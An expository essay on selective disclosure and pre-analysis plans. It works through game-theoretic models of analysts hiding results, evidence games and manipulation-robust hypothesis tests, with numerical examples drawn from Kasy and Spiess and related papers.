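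Showing only the highest result and showing only the lowest cannot both leave the reader worse off than seeing a random result. Suppose the analyst draws two results and tosses a coin to decide whether to show the higher or the lower. A reader who doesn't know how the coin fell has in effect seen one random result. Telling the reader whether it was the higher or the lower can only add information, so at least one of them must be as useful as a random result. When noise is symmetric, the highest and the lowest are equally informative, so neither can be worse than a random result for every decision.

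This can make selection attractive to a reader when each result takes a lot of work to check. For example, an examiner with time to mark only one answer may learn more by letting the candidate choose the question, if luck in the answers is roughly normally distributed.

This correction requires the reader to know how many results there were. Suppose analysts run either one trial or ten, with equal probability, and the reader cannot tell which. The reader can subtract only the average bias of 0.77, which is too much if there was one trial and too little if there were ten. The corrected report has a variance of 1.26, so it is less precise than a single result reported without selection.

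### When doubt costs the analyst

Readers' uncertainty about how many results exist can also hurt the analyst, even one who hides nothing. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) model an analyst who runs one experiment in public, and may then be able to run more in private and choose which of those to reveal. Only the analyst knows how many private experiments are possible, a number they call the analyst's type or *capacity*. They have in mind drug companies, which must register some trials with the FDA but can run others after approval.

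Their opening example has a good state and a bad one, and three actions worth 0, 2 and 3 to the analyst. The actions could be refusing a drug, approving it for some patients and approving it for everyone. The decision-maker prefers refusal if the chance that the drug is good is below one third, full approval if it is above two thirds, and partial approval in between. The chance starts at one quarter.

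If the analyst could promise to run nothing further, the best public trial for the analyst would pass every good drug and two thirds of bad ones. Three quarters of all drugs would then pass, and a third of those would be good, which is just enough for partial approval. The analyst's average payoff would be ¾ × 2, or 1.5. A trial that always revealed the truth would lead to full approval for one drug in four, for an average payoff of 0.75.

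Without that promise, the plan can fail. After a pass, an analyst who can run a second trial has good reason to run a decisive one in private. If the drug is good, the analyst reveals the result and gets 3, and if it is bad, the analyst hides the result and keeps 2. Suppose half of all analysts can do this. A decision-maker who sees only a pass must then allow for a hidden failure, so the chance that the drug is good drops from one third to one fifth, and the decision-maker refuses.

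If the decision-maker knows that the analyst can run exactly three private experiments, the analyst can run three deliberately uninformative ones and show all three results. The decision-maker learns nothing about the drug from them, but knows that none has been withheld, because they account for every experiment the analyst could have run. Dai and colleagues prove that the analyst gets the full 1.5 in every equilibrium when the decision-maker knows how many experiments the analyst can run.

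When capacity is uncertain, the analyst can recover part of the loss by making the public trial harder to pass. In the example, one equilibrium works as follows:

1. The analyst makes the public trial strict enough that a pass means a 4/9 chance that the drug is good. Nine drugs in sixteen pass.
2. After a pass, an analyst who can run a second trial runs one that good drugs always pass and bad drugs pass 40% of the time.
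3. The analyst reveals the second result if it is a pass, which raises the chance to two thirds and earns full approval.
4. A public pass with nothing added leaves the decision-maker at exactly one third, which is still enough for partial approval.

The average payoff is now about 1.31. Analysts who can run the second trial still average 1.5, and those who cannot average about 1.13. The whole loss falls on the analysts who had no chance to hide anything, just as Dye's honest managers lose out because of the others.

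The analyst's loss is small when there are only two possible levels of capacity, but harder to avoid when there are more. An analyst who can run one more experiment than a rival can copy the rival's strategy and then add a decisive trial at the end. If analysts were getting their full payoff, each extra experiment would therefore have to raise that payoff by at least some fixed amount. Payoffs have a ceiling, so this is impossible with enough levels of capacity. If readers are nearly certain of the capacity, however, there is an equilibrium in which the analyst loses very little.

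The loss arises only if the analyst could still gain by revealing more than the planned result. When the decision is yes or no, a pass already gets the analyst the best outcome, so the analyst has no reason to run a second trial. There is then an equilibrium with no loss, whatever readers believe about the analyst's capacity.

Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, reach a result more favourable to the analyst, even though all the analyst's experiments are private. In their example a product is good with probability one half, and the buyer wants to be at least 75% sure. An analyst who could commit would use one test that bad products pass a third of the time. An analyst who cannot commit repeats a stricter test as often as possible and shows the buyer a pass if there is one. Suppose the chance of having exactly one attempt is a half, of two a quarter, of three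 an eighth, and so on. Bad products then pass the stricter test only 20% of the time. Over all the attempts, a bad product still gets a pass one time in three, so a buyer who sees a pass is rightly 75% sure.

Arieli and Stewart extend this to decisions with more than two options, where Dai and colleagues find a loss. The results differ because the papers make different assumptions about what readers may believe when they see something unexpected. In Arieli and Stewart's main result, readers may dismiss conclusive proof if they did not expect the analyst to offer it, so the analyst is not tempted to look for it. Dai and colleagues require readers to accept such proof, which is the more natural assumption for a trial that the regulator can check. When Arieli and Stewart add a similar requirement, they need essentially the same condition as Dai and colleagues for the analyst to avoid a loss.

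An earlier model by Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014) also has an analyst who runs costly experiments in private, one after another, and then shows whichever outcomes help. In Lou's model, the analyst must report every result up to some point and can hide only the later ones, but is still tempted to do so. In Lou's example, a professor seeks a raise from a dean who doubts that the professor's research is good. If the dean could see every test, passing a lenient test, which bad research passes three times in eight, would earn the professor a small raise. In private, the professor would always follow a pass with a decisive second test and hide the result if the research failed it, so the dean would discount the pass. The professor's best remaining option is a single test that bad research passes one time in sixteen.

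Analysts therefore have their own reason to want a binding limit on how many tests they can run or hide, even when the decision is a simple yes or no. If that capacity could be arbitrarily large, there is always an equilibrium in which the decision-maker suspects one more hidden failure behind every report, and the analyst can only reveal the whole truth. In the drug example, this halves the analyst's payoff from 1.5 to 0.75. A limit that everyone can verify rules out this equilibrium.

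A cap on the number of experiments protects the analyst's credibility, but the decision-maker may not want one because of what the experiments can reveal. After a pass in the 1.5 plan, the decision-maker is indifferent between partial approval and refusal, and so does no better than by refusing every drug without a trial. If suspicion were strong enough to make the analyst disclose everything, the decision-maker could approve every good drug and refuse every bad one.

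## Which decision rules hold up if they are fixed in advance?

A sceptical reader waits for the report and then draws the best inference from it. If the decision-maker instead commits to a rule in advance, the analyst knows which decision each report will lead to, so the choice of rule can influence what the analyst shows.

This power has limits. In the two-site example, announcing the naive reader's rule in advance would not stop analysts from hiding their bad estimates.

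### Why extra results can never hurt

Kasy and Spiess work out which rules survive the analyst's response when the analyst sends no message before seeing the data. For every set of available results, the decision-maker has some intended outcome, such as rejecting the null hypothesis. A rule that delivers all the intended outcomes exists exactly when two conditions hold:

1. The outcomes are *monotone*, meaning that an analyst never does worse by having more results.
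2. The outcomes depend only on the available results, and not on anything else the analyst knows.

The proof starts from the analyst's ability to hide results. Whatever rule the decision-maker announces, the analyst sends whichever subset of the available results leads to the decision the analyst likes best. An analyst with only *X*₁ can send *X*₁ or nothing, while an analyst with both results can also send *X*₂ or the pair. Extra results add possible reports without removing any, so the best decision the analyst can get is at least as good as before. The analyst's other knowledge does not change the decision each report leads to, so it cannot change the best decision available.

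Conversely, if the intended outcomes meet both conditions, the decision-maker can announce them as the rule. No analyst gains by hiding anything, so analysts may as well report everything, and each gets the intended outcome.

The naive reader's rule fails the first condition. It rejects the null when an analyst has only an estimate of 2.0, but not when the analyst also has one of −0.5. Once analysts choose what to report in response to the rule, it in effect rejects whenever *X*₁, *X*₂ or the pair passes. This effective rule is monotone, and its error rate is 11% when both sites produce estimates.

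The second condition prevents the decision-maker from using the analyst's expertise. Suppose the analyst knows that a faulty monitor ruined the measurements at the second site. The decision-maker would like to ignore *X*₂, but an analyst with a working monitor and a disappointing *X*₂ would also claim that the monitor was faulty. Kasy and Spiess conclude that the decision-maker cannot use this kind of knowledge unless the analyst sends a message before the data arrive.

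Monotonicity restricts the decision-maker only because an analyst who hides a result can plausibly claim it was never delivered. If both sites were certain to deliver, the decision-maker could refuse any incomplete report without ever turning away an honest analyst. The restriction also disappears when the analyst and the decision-maker want the same thing, since the analyst then has no reason to hide anything.

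### What the surviving rules cost

Suppose the decision-maker wants a false rejection rate of at most 5%, whichever sites deliver results. They can start from a *full-data test*, defined on every result that could be available, with a size of 5%. If the analyst leaves a result out, the decision-maker assumes it had the worst possible value for the analyst.

No monotone rule can be more lenient than this. Under such a rule, having *X*₁ alone must never be better for the analyst than having *X*₁ together with the least favorable *X*₂. The decision-maker can therefore be no more lenient toward *X*₁ alone than the full-data test would be with that *X*₂.

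Two rules of this kind are:

- **The conservative rule** rejects only if the analyst shows both results and the pooled statistic exceeds 1.645.
- **The *X*₁-only rule** rejects if the analyst shows *X*₁ and it exceeds 1.645, and ignores *X*₂ altogether.

If the true effect is 1, equal to the standard error of each estimate, the pooled statistic averages 1.41 and exceeds 1.645 about 41% of the time. Both results exist only 45% of the time, so the conservative rule has power 0.45 × 0.41, or about 0.18. A single result exceeds 1.645 about 26% of the time, and *X*₁ exists 90% of the time, so the *X*₁-only rule has power 0.90 × 0.26, or about 0.23.

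The table adds a third monotone rule, which rejects if any result the analyst shows exceeds 1.95. If two results are both useless, there is a 5% chance that at least one exceeds this threshold. The first two rows are benchmarks that the decision-maker cannot count on. All figures are averages over the possible combinations of sites that deliver.

| | False rejections (no effect) | Power, effect of 1 | Power, effect of 2 |
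|---|---|---|---|
| Both results always exist, and the analyst shows both | 5.0% | 41% | 88% |
| Results may be missing, but the analyst shows all that exist | 4.8% | 31% | 72% |
| Conservative rule | 2.3% | 18% | 40% |
| *X*₁-only rule | 4.5% | 23% | 57% |
| Any result above 1.95 | 3.5% | 22% | 60% |

Missing data alone reduce the power against an effect of 1 from 41% to 31%, and no rule can recover that loss. The further drop from 31% to 23% comes from the analyst's ability to hide results.

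The *X*₁-only rule ignores half the evidence but still beats the conservative rule, because the second site so often fails to deliver. With an effect of 1, the conservative rule would do better only if the second site delivered more than about 63% of the time. The conservative rule becomes almost useless with more sites. In the ten-site version, all ten deliver only about 2.4% of the time, so the rule cannot reject more often than that, however well the treatment works.

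No single rule is best for every effect, so a decision-maker needs a view about likely effects before choosing one. The *X*₁-only rule is slightly better than the any-result rule when the effect is 1 and slightly worse when it is 2. Kasy and Spiess find that the *X*₁-only rule is best for a decision-maker who is sure that the effect, if there is one, is 0.3.

### When commitment gains nothing

All these rules require the decision-maker to stick to them after seeing the evidence. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2016), in *Evidence Games*, prove that in a large class of disclosure problems, a decision-maker who simply responds to the evidence does just as well as one who commits to a rule in advance.

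In their example, a dean wants to pay a professor what the professor is worth. Half of all professors have no evidence about their worth and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good news, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The last quarter have bad news and are worth 30. If the dean doesn't commit to a pay rule in advance, professors with good news show it and get 90. Those with bad news say nothing, and the dean pays everyone who says nothing 50, their average worth.

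A dean who could commit to salaries in advance might try to get professors to reveal bad news. Professors with bad news will reveal it only if doing so earns them at least as much as silence, but they are worth less than professors with no evidence. Paying them more than the silent professors would move at least one group's salary further from what that group is worth. The dean therefore does best by paying both groups 50, the same salary as without commitment.

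Commitment can still help if the two sides are stuck in a bad equilibrium. Suppose some professors have both an acceptance and a rejection. The dean might believe that anyone who shows an acceptance is probably hiding a rejection, and pay everyone the overall average of 60 whatever they show. Professors then have no reason to show anything, so the dean never sees evidence against this belief. Hart and colleagues exclude such cases with an assumption they call *truth-leaning*, which says that agents tell the whole truth when they lose nothing by it and that the dean takes unexpected evidence at face value.

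Two of their other assumptions fit the analyst in a testing problem. Everyone wants the highest reward whatever evidence they hold, and they can hide evidence but not forge it. The first assumption is important. If professors with bad news wanted a salary near 50, perhaps because higher pay brought unwelcome duties, the dean could promise 30 for bad news and 75 for silence. Professors with bad news would then reveal it, since 30 is closer to 50 than 75 is. But the dean would have to keep the promise and overpay the silent professors, who are worth only 60.

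The dean's choice of salary fits testing less well. Hart and colleagues assume that the dean can pick any figure on a scale and always prefers one closer to the right value, whereas a regulator can only approve or refuse. Jiang (2020) shows in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* that the argument can fail when the choice is limited in this way. In one example, half of all new aircraft designs are bad, and the maker of a bad design has evidence of its failings two thirds of the time. The regulator gains 1 by approving a good design and loses 2 by approving a bad one, so it should approve a design only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the design is good.

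If makers revealed all their bad evidence, a silent maker's design would have a 75% chance of being good, and the regulator would approve it. Makers with bad evidence would then hide it, the chance would fall to 50%, and the regulator would refuse every design. Hiding would then gain nothing, so truth-leaning makers, who reveal their evidence when they gain nothing by hiding it, would reveal it again. The cycle would restart, so no truth-leaning equilibrium exists.

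Commitment does not help this regulator either. Makers can always stay silent, so under any rule the regulator approves designs with failings their makers know about at least as often as designs with no evidence. Approving both would lose 0.5 per design on average, while refusing everything loses nothing. Hart and colleagues also cite Glazer and Rubinstein's earlier work on accept-or-reject decisions, in which the best rule fixed in advance always matches the outcome of some equilibrium without commitment. A regulator who weighs expected gains against expected losses may therefore need commitment only to avoid worse equilibria.

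A limit on size is a different kind of goal, because it restricts how often a rule would reject across all the data sets that a useless treatment could produce. It doesn't determine what to decide after seeing one data set, since either decision would be consistent with some rule of size 5%. The limit can therefore constrain a decision-maker only through a rule fixed in advance. Hart and colleagues compare a committed rule with what the decision-maker would choose after seeing the evidence, but that choice is undefined for a decision-maker who cares only about size and power.

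### Setting the bar too high or too low on purpose

In evidence games, the evidence exists before anyone sees the rule. If the analyst can work on the evidence, the rule affects how much work they do, and committing to a rule can help even a decision-maker who weighs expected losses. Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun (2023), in *Testing under information manipulation*, study a manager who hires candidates by test score. Unfit candidates can make a hidden effort to raise their scores, and the manager announces the pass mark before candidates decide how much effort to make. A pass mark is *harsh* if it is higher than the manager would choose after the candidate's effort is over, and *soft* if it is lower.

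One of their examples is simple enough to work through:

- An unfit candidate who makes no effort gets a score between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
- A fit candidate's score is distributed like the better of two such draws.
- By making an effort *e*, at a cost of *e*²/2, an unfit candidate gets a fit candidate's score with probability *e*.
- At a pass mark of *s*, this effort raises the chance of passing by *e* × *s*(1 − *s*), so the candidate chooses *e* = *s*(1 − *s*).

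Effort is greatest at a pass mark of one half. It falls to zero as the pass mark approaches 0, where everyone passes anyway, or 1, where nobody does. The manager can therefore discourage effort by raising a pass mark that is above one half or lowering one that is below it.

If there are two fit candidates for every unfit one, and hiring an unfit candidate is as bad as rejecting a fit one, a manager who can't commit to a pass mark in advance ends up with one of about 0.23. Being able to commit lowers it to about 0.20. With three unfit candidates for every two fit ones, commitment instead raises the pass mark from 0.82 to 0.87. Commitment recovers only about 4% of what the manager loses to manipulation in the first case and about 10% in the second.

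If effort mainly helps good candidates show their quality, the manager wants to encourage it, and the advice reverses. The pass mark should be soft when most candidates are unfit and harsh when most are fit. Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun also show that the manager can usually do better with a menu. Candidates who admit they are unfit get a fixed chance of the job without a test, and only those who claim to be fit take the test. Because unfit candidates no longer spend effort raising their scores, the manager can hire fewer of them.

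They see the FDA's "breakthrough" designation as a possible real case of a soft standard. The designation goes to drugs whose early evidence suggests a large improvement on existing treatments, and the FDA has approved several of these drugs even though later trials found limited benefit. The model predicts a lenient standard for promising drugs when manipulation is the main concern. But a regulator who cared only about getting new treatments to desperate patients would be lenient too, so the approvals are weak evidence for the model.

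A stricter standard works best against fabrication in at least one model. *Test Design Under Falsification* (2022) considers agents who can secretly falsify the quality being tested, at a cost. The decision-maker does best by setting the standard higher than they need and giving agents who fall short of it some chance of approval, so that those agents have less reason to falsify.

### The temptation to bend the rule

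A manager who has committed to a pass mark of 0.20 has to hire some candidates they would rather reject. Regulators face the same problem. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, give the example of an agency that publishes its approval rule for new drugs and then rejects a drug whose trial data meet every condition.

Bayesian decision-makers, who start with beliefs and update them as data arrive, have no reason to abandon a rule they fixed in advance when the data come from nature and nobody is responding to the rule, because it already prescribes the best action for each possible data set. Lim and Park show that other decision-makers can want to abandon their rule even when no analyst is trying to influence them. One example is someone who uses a *minimax* rule, which makes the worst case as mild as possible. A Bayesian who began with a particular, very unfavourable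 set of beliefs would choose the same rule. A decision-maker who finds those beliefs unreasonable once the data are in will want to abandon it.

The conservative rule puts the decision-maker in a similar position. Suppose an analyst reports *X*₁ = 3.5 and says that the second site never delivered. A useless treatment produces an estimate that high about twice in 10,000 trials. The rule still requires the decision-maker to refuse, even though the pair could fail the pooled test only if *X*₂ were below about −1.17, which would happen 12% of the time with a useless treatment and far less often with one that works.

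The analyst is also very probably telling the truth. Under the conservative rule, leaving out a result guarantees refusal, so nobody gains by hiding one. As long as the decision-maker keeps to the rule, almost every missing result is missing for an innocent reason. Refusing these analysts looks pointless, and the situation is common because 55% of analysts lack at least one result. But if the decision-maker starts to make exceptions for single strong results, analysts with a poor second result will leave it out and give the same innocent explanation. If the exception covers every lone result above 1.645, the error rate when both sites deliver rises back to 11%.

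The *X*₁-only rule causes less hardship, because only the 10% of analysts without *X*₁ have no chance of passing, but it can tempt the decision-maker to make exceptions. Suppose an analyst shows *X*₁ = 1.5 and *X*₂ = 3.0, which pool to a statistic of 3.18. Under the rule, the decision-maker does not reject the null hypothesis, although the two results together are much stronger evidence than a lone *X*₁ of 1.7, which would pass. A decision-maker who accepts *X*₁ on its own and also accepts any pair that passes when pooled raises the error rate from 5% to about 8% when both sites return results.

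## What does a pre-analysis plan add?

Under every rule so far, the decision-maker has had to choose one full-data test for all analysts. An analyst with one working site faces the same test as an analyst with two, even though each could have said in advance which sites would work. An analyst sends a *pre-analysis plan* before seeing the data, so the decision-maker can learn this while the analyst still has little reason to lie about it.

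### The model with a message

The full model of Kasy and Spiess has four steps:

1. The decision-maker announces which messages the analyst may send, and a rule that sets a decision for every combination of message and reported results.
2. The analyst receives a private signal, π, and sends a message.
3. The analyst sees the available results and reports some or all of them.
4. The decision-maker applies the rule to the message and the report.

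The signal represents expertise about the treatment, such as how large its effect is likely to be, or about the data, such as which hospitals will manage to enrol patients. Kasy and Spiess assume that the signal carries no information about the random error in the estimates, and that this error does not affect which results become available. The analyst therefore cannot have looked at the data before sending the message, and sites cannot drop out because their results look bad.

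Only the decision-maker makes a commitment. The analyst can still ignore the plan afterwards, and the plan matters only because the decision-maker has promised to treat the same report differently depending on the plan. In *Rationalizing Pre-Analysis Plans*, Kasy and Spiess (2022) make this point about an earlier model, in which the decision-maker's commitment creates a commitment device for the analyst.

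### Which outcomes a message makes possible

Write *a*(π, *X*_*J*) for the outcome that the decision-maker intends when the analyst has signal π and results *X*_*J* from the set of sites *J*. Let *v* be the analyst's payoff, which rises with the decision. Kasy and Spiess prove that some rule delivers all the intended outcomes exactly when two conditions hold:

1. *Truthful message.* For any two signals π and π′, E[*v*(*a*(π′, *X*_*J*)) | π] ≤ E[*v*(*a*(π, *X*_*J*)) | π]. An analyst with signal π expects to do at least as well by announcing π as by pretending to have π′.
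2. *Monotonicity.* For any signal π and any smaller set of sites *I* within *J*, *a*(π, *X*_*I*) ≤ *a*(π, *X*_*J*). Once the analyst has sent the message, having more results never hurts.

Monotonicity is still necessary because the analyst can hide results after sending the message, but it now applies separately to each message. Without a message, a decision-maker who rejects the null for a lone *X*₁ of 2.0 must also reject it for the pair 2.0 and −0.5. With a message, the decision-maker can reject for the lone 2.0 but not for the pair, if the analyst said beforehand how many sites there would be.

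The truthful-message condition limits how far the decision-maker can go with this. If the analyst who knows that a faulty monitor has ruined the measurements at the second site says so in advance, the decision-maker can safely test *X*₁ alone. An analyst with two working monitors could make the same claim, but would be giving up the second result without knowing whether it will be good or bad. If the true effect is 1, testing *X*₁ alone gives a 26% chance of rejection and testing the pair gives 41%, so this analyst prefers to be honest. After seeing estimates of 2.0 and −0.5, the same analyst would want to blame the monitor, but that claim had to be made in advance.

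An analyst may have a reason to misreport the number of sites. Suppose one privately expects the treatment to do harm, with an effect of −1. The test on the pair of results then passes about 0.1% of the time and the test on a single result about 0.4%, because pooling makes the harm easier to detect. This analyst would rather pretend to have one site. Kasy and Spiess rule this out in the two-site example by assuming that the analyst's only private information is which sites will deliver. Both tests have a size of at most 5%, so misreporting would not push the false-rejection rate above that level.

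### Forecasts and menus

The truthful-message condition is an old idea from forecasting. Suppose a weather forecaster loses pay equal to the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% loses 0.21 on average by saying 70%, and 0.25 by saying 90%. Statisticians call a payment scheme a *proper scoring rule* if honesty is always the forecaster's best choice. In the model, the analyst's message corresponds to the forecast and the decision to the pay.

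Leonard Savage worked out in 1971 what all such schemes look like, and Kasy and Spiess carry this result over to their model. An honest analyst's expected payoff must be a convex function of their beliefs, meaning a curve that never bends downwards. For example, suppose that *X*₁ is certain to arrive, that the true effect is 1, and that the analyst privately puts the chance of getting *X*₂ at *p*. The decision-maker offers two tests:

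- A test of *X*₁ alone has a 26% chance of rejecting, whatever *p* is.
- A test of the pair has a chance of 41% × *p*, because it never rejects if *X*₂ is missing.

The lines cross where *p* is about 63%. The analyst picks whichever test is better for them, so their payoff is flat up to that point and then rises, which makes it convex. The decision-maker can infer from this choice whether *p* is above or below 63%. The analyst has no reason to mislead, because the decision-maker uses the information only to apply the test the analyst wants.

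The decision-maker in this example offers a menu of tests and never asks for a probability. Kasy and Spiess prove that the decision-maker loses nothing by this. Under any rule that asks the analyst to announce a signal, each possible announcement fixes how the decision-maker will respond to every report. The decision-maker can instead put all these responses on a menu, and an analyst who would have announced π honestly will pick the response that belongs to π. Conversely, the decision-maker can turn any menu into a rule of this kind by attaching to each signal the item that an analyst with that signal would pick. A pre-analysis plan is a choice from such a menu, so no more elaborate exchange before the data arrive could achieve anything that a well-chosen menu of plans cannot.

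### Let the analyst choose the test

For hypothesis tests, Kasy and Spiess find the best menu. They assume that the decision-maker wants as much power as possible while keeping the size at or below 5%, whatever the analyst's signal and whichever results are available. The decision-maker can achieve this as follows:

1. Before seeing the data, the analyst names any full-data test with a size of at most 5%.
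2. The analyst reports whichever results they like.
3. The decision-maker fills in each missing result with the value that is worst for the analyst, and applies the named test.

A test *t* assigns a probability of rejection to each complete data set. After a partial report, the decision-maker rejects with the lowest probability that *t* assigns to any complete data set consistent with the report. The decision-maker handles missing results the same way without a plan, but with a plan the analyst picks *t*.

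The decision-maker controls the test's size by filling in the missing results with the values least favorable to rejection. The true values are among those considered, so the test rejects no more often than *t* would on the complete data, which is at most 5% of the time when the null is true. This holds whichever results are missing and whatever the analyst believes, because every test on the menu is valid. An analyst with foolish beliefs will choose a test with low power, but its size will still be at most 5%.

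No other implementable rule has more power. Take any rival rule that controls size, and fix the analyst's signal. When all results are available, the rival is itself a full-data test with a size of at most 5%, so the analyst could name it in the plan. When some results are missing, monotonicity again means that the rival is no more likely to reject than it would be with the worst possible values filled in. The decision-maker would fill in those same values if the analyst had named the rival as their test. So for every rival there is a plan at least as powerful, and the analyst, who wants rejections, will choose the most powerful plan.

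As Kasy and Spiess say in their slides, the analyst and the decision-maker are aligned once the size constraint is in place. They disagree about how often to reject a true null hypothesis, but the menu limits that rate, and among valid tests both want the most powerful. This assumes the decision-maker is happy to see any false null rejected. An editor who wants to publish only large effects would have to change the null hypothesis to test whether the effect exceeds some minimum instead of zero.

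### Two sites, with a plan

In the two-site example, the analyst knows which sites will deliver when they write the plan. The best plan is to register exactly those sites, report all of them, and reject if the pooled statistic exceeds 1.645. The table compares this with the *X*₁-only rule for a true effect of 1:

| Sites that deliver | How often | Test under the plan | Power of the *X*₁-only rule | Power with a plan |
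|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 45% | Pooled pair | 26% | 41% |
| First only | 45% | *X*₁ | 26% | 26% |
| Second only | 5% | *X*₂ | 0% | 26% |
| Neither | 5% | None | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | | 23% | 31% |

For an effect of 2, power rises from 57% to 72%, the same as if analysts showed all their results. Most of the gain comes from analysts with two results, who can now pool them. The plan doesn't recover the power lost when sites fail to deliver.

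A pre-analysis plan can recover more power when there are more sites. In the ten-site version, where the conservative rule was almost useless, an analyst who registers the sites that will deliver data has about 83% power against an effect of 1.

The plan also removes the hard cases that tempted the decision-maker to bend the rule. An analyst whose second site never opened registers only the first, and an estimate of 3.5 passes. An analyst with estimates of 1.5 and 3.0 has registered both sites, and the pooled statistic of 3.18 passes. If an analyst registers two sites and reports one, the decision-maker can refuse without worrying about turning away an honest analyst, because analysts who know which sites will produce estimates register only those. The temptation returns when analysts are unsure, since an honest analyst may then register a site that produces no estimate.

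### Working out the best plan

A tutorial for *pap app*, the software that accompanies the paper, considers an analyst who plans an experiment in three villages but is unsure which villages will yield results. The analyst will test the treatment separately in each village and record only whether the result is significant at the 5% level. They expect to complete the experiment with probability 0.9 in the first village, 0.7 in the second and 0.5 in the third. The null hypothesis is that the treatment works in none of the villages.

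Each village can end up significant, not significant or missing, so there are 27 possible reports, and the plan has to set a rejection probability for each. The analyst wants the probabilities that give the greatest expected power, which is a weighted sum of the 27 numbers. The weights come from the analyst's own beliefs about how likely each report is. The constraints are simple too:

- Averaged over what a useless treatment would produce in all three villages, the rejection probability is at most 5%.
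- Every rejection probability lies between 0 and 1.
- No partial report gets a higher rejection probability than any complete data set consistent with it.

A problem with a weighted sum to maximise and constraints of this sort is a *linear programme*, and standard software solves it quickly. In this example the solution is:

| Villages with a significant result | Probability of rejecting |
|---|---|
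| Any two, or all three | 1 |
| First only | 0.947 |
| Second only, third only or none | 0 |

If a village is missing, the decision-maker counts it as not significant. For example, if the second village is missing, the decision-maker rejects with probability 0.947 when only the first is significant, and doesn't reject when only the third is.

The odd figure of 0.947 has a simple explanation. The obvious plan would be to rely on the first village, which is the most likely to deliver, and reject whenever it is significant. That already uses up the whole 5%. The best plan also rejects when the first village fails but the other two both succeed, which happens 0.24% of the time with a useless treatment. To pay for this, the decision-maker has to turn away about one in nineteen of the cases in which only the first village is significant. (When the tutorial applies the plan, it treats 0.947 as 1.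 That would raise the error rate to 5.2%.)

Plans usually leave little of the decision to chance. Kasy and Spiess show that, when the test takes only finitely many values, the analyst never needs more than one rejection probability strictly between 0 and 1. They also show that any test that uses the full 5% and leaves nothing to chance is the best choice under some set of beliefs about the data, so a strange-looking plan doesn't prove bad faith.

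If the analyst knows which results will arrive, they don't need the linear programme, because Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved this problem in the 1930s. The analyst wants the highest chance of rejection under their own beliefs, but the data sets that lead to rejection can have a total probability of at most 5% under the null hypothesis. So they rank the data sets by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the data under their beliefs (averaged over all the effects they think possible) divided by the probability under the null. They then reject for the data sets with the highest ratios, adding more until the total probability under the null reaches 5%.

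When the effect is the same at both sites, this leads to the pooled test whatever positive effect the analyst expects. The analyst's expertise matters more if the effect differs between sites. Suppose they expect an effect of 2 at the first site and 1 at the second. The likelihood ratio then rises with 2*X*₁ + *X*₂, so the best test gives the first site double weight. If they are right, this test has 72% power, compared with 68% for equal weights and 64% for *X*₁ alone. A decision-maker without the analyst's knowledge could not have chosen these weights. If the analyst is wrong, the test loses power but its size is still 5%.

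### An example with button presses

To see how much the exact form of a plan matters, Kasy and Spiess build a numerical example on a 2018 experiment by Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope. In the experiment, paid online workers pressed buttons under 15 incentives and three control conditions. DellaVigna and Pope had asked 208 academic experts to predict the effect of each incentive. Kasy and Spiess use the average forecast as the analyst's best guess and the spread of the forecasts as a measure of the analyst's uncertainty.

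In the example, the analyst plans to test two of the incentives, with 100 participants each. One pays 4 cents per 100 presses, and the other gives a 1% chance of winning a dollar for the same work. The comparison group earns 1 cent per 100 presses. The null hypothesis is that neither incentive makes a difference.

If both arms are certain to go ahead, the likelihood-ratio plan rejects when the pair of estimates falls outside an ellipse, which is awkward to explain in a plan. The standard Wald test is simpler and loses very little power. It combines the squares of the two estimates, adjusts for their shared comparison group, and rejects if the total exceeds 6.

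Kasy and Spiess then let the arms fail, so that the 4-cent arm goes ahead with probability 0.5 and the lottery arm with probability 0.7:

| Plan | Expected power if both arms are certain | Expected power if either may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible plan | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Wald test with a separate critical value for each set of arms that may arrive | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Wald test on one fixed set of arms | 0.50 | 0.26 |

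The best fixed set in the uncertain case is the lottery arm alone, even though the analyst will have results from the 4-cent arm half the time. Registering both arms would give power only when both go ahead, which happens 35% of the time, so the expected power would be 0.35 × 0.50, or about 0.18. A plan that lists separate critical values recovers most of the difference and requires only three numbers.

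Most of the fall from 0.52 to 0.32 is due to missing data. Even an analyst who knew in advance which arms would go ahead would get no more than about 0.36 from Wald tests, because there would be no arm to test in 15% of cases and only one in another 50%.

All these figures depend on the forecasts. Kasy and Spiess offer them as an illustration, noting that the spread of opinion among experts differs from any one expert's uncertainty and that the real experiment had about 550 participants per arm. An analyst with narrower or more lopsided beliefs might lose more by choosing the simple test.

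### The work that plans take

Kasy and Spiess concede that their model leaves out the work of writing a complicated plan, so in the model a plan can cover every contingency. Sarfati and Vilfort (2025), in *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans*, emphasise that real plans can't, because researchers have limited time and attention. If plans take a lot of work, requiring one is not always worthwhile. Jagadeesan and Viviano (2025), in *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind*, compare a costly experiment that has a plan with a cheaper study open to manipulation, and find that the better choice for a journal depends on the costs.

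Kasy and Spiess's 2022 model centers on a different cost, which the analyst pays for each result they report. The decision-maker knows how many results exist, and a plan helps only if there are many of them and reporting is expensive. Suppose, for example, that the analyst can run 20 independent tests, and that reporting each result costs 30% of what a rejection is worth, so the analyst will report at most three. A useless treatment produces at least three significant results out of 20 about 7.5% of the time, which is too often. Requiring four would bring this down to 1.6%, but then the analyst would report nothing. With a plan, the analyst names 16 of the tests in advance, and the decision-maker rejects if at least three of those are significant, which happens by chance 4.3% of the time. If reporting were free, the decision-maker could require four out of 20 without a plan.

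Kasy and Spiess had replaced this model with the present one by October 2023, and last revised the paper in July 2024. Kasy's list of publications, *Research*, still listed it as a working paper in 2026. In the earlier version, a decision-maker doesn't need plans when there are few results and reporting them is little burden. In the later version, plans are valuable even when reporting is no burden, because the decision-maker doesn't know which results exist.

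### Several hypotheses

The testing theorem covers a single null hypothesis, which may combine several effects, as in the button-press example. A rejection there shows that at least one incentive made a difference, but not which one. Kasy and Spiess leave that question for later work.

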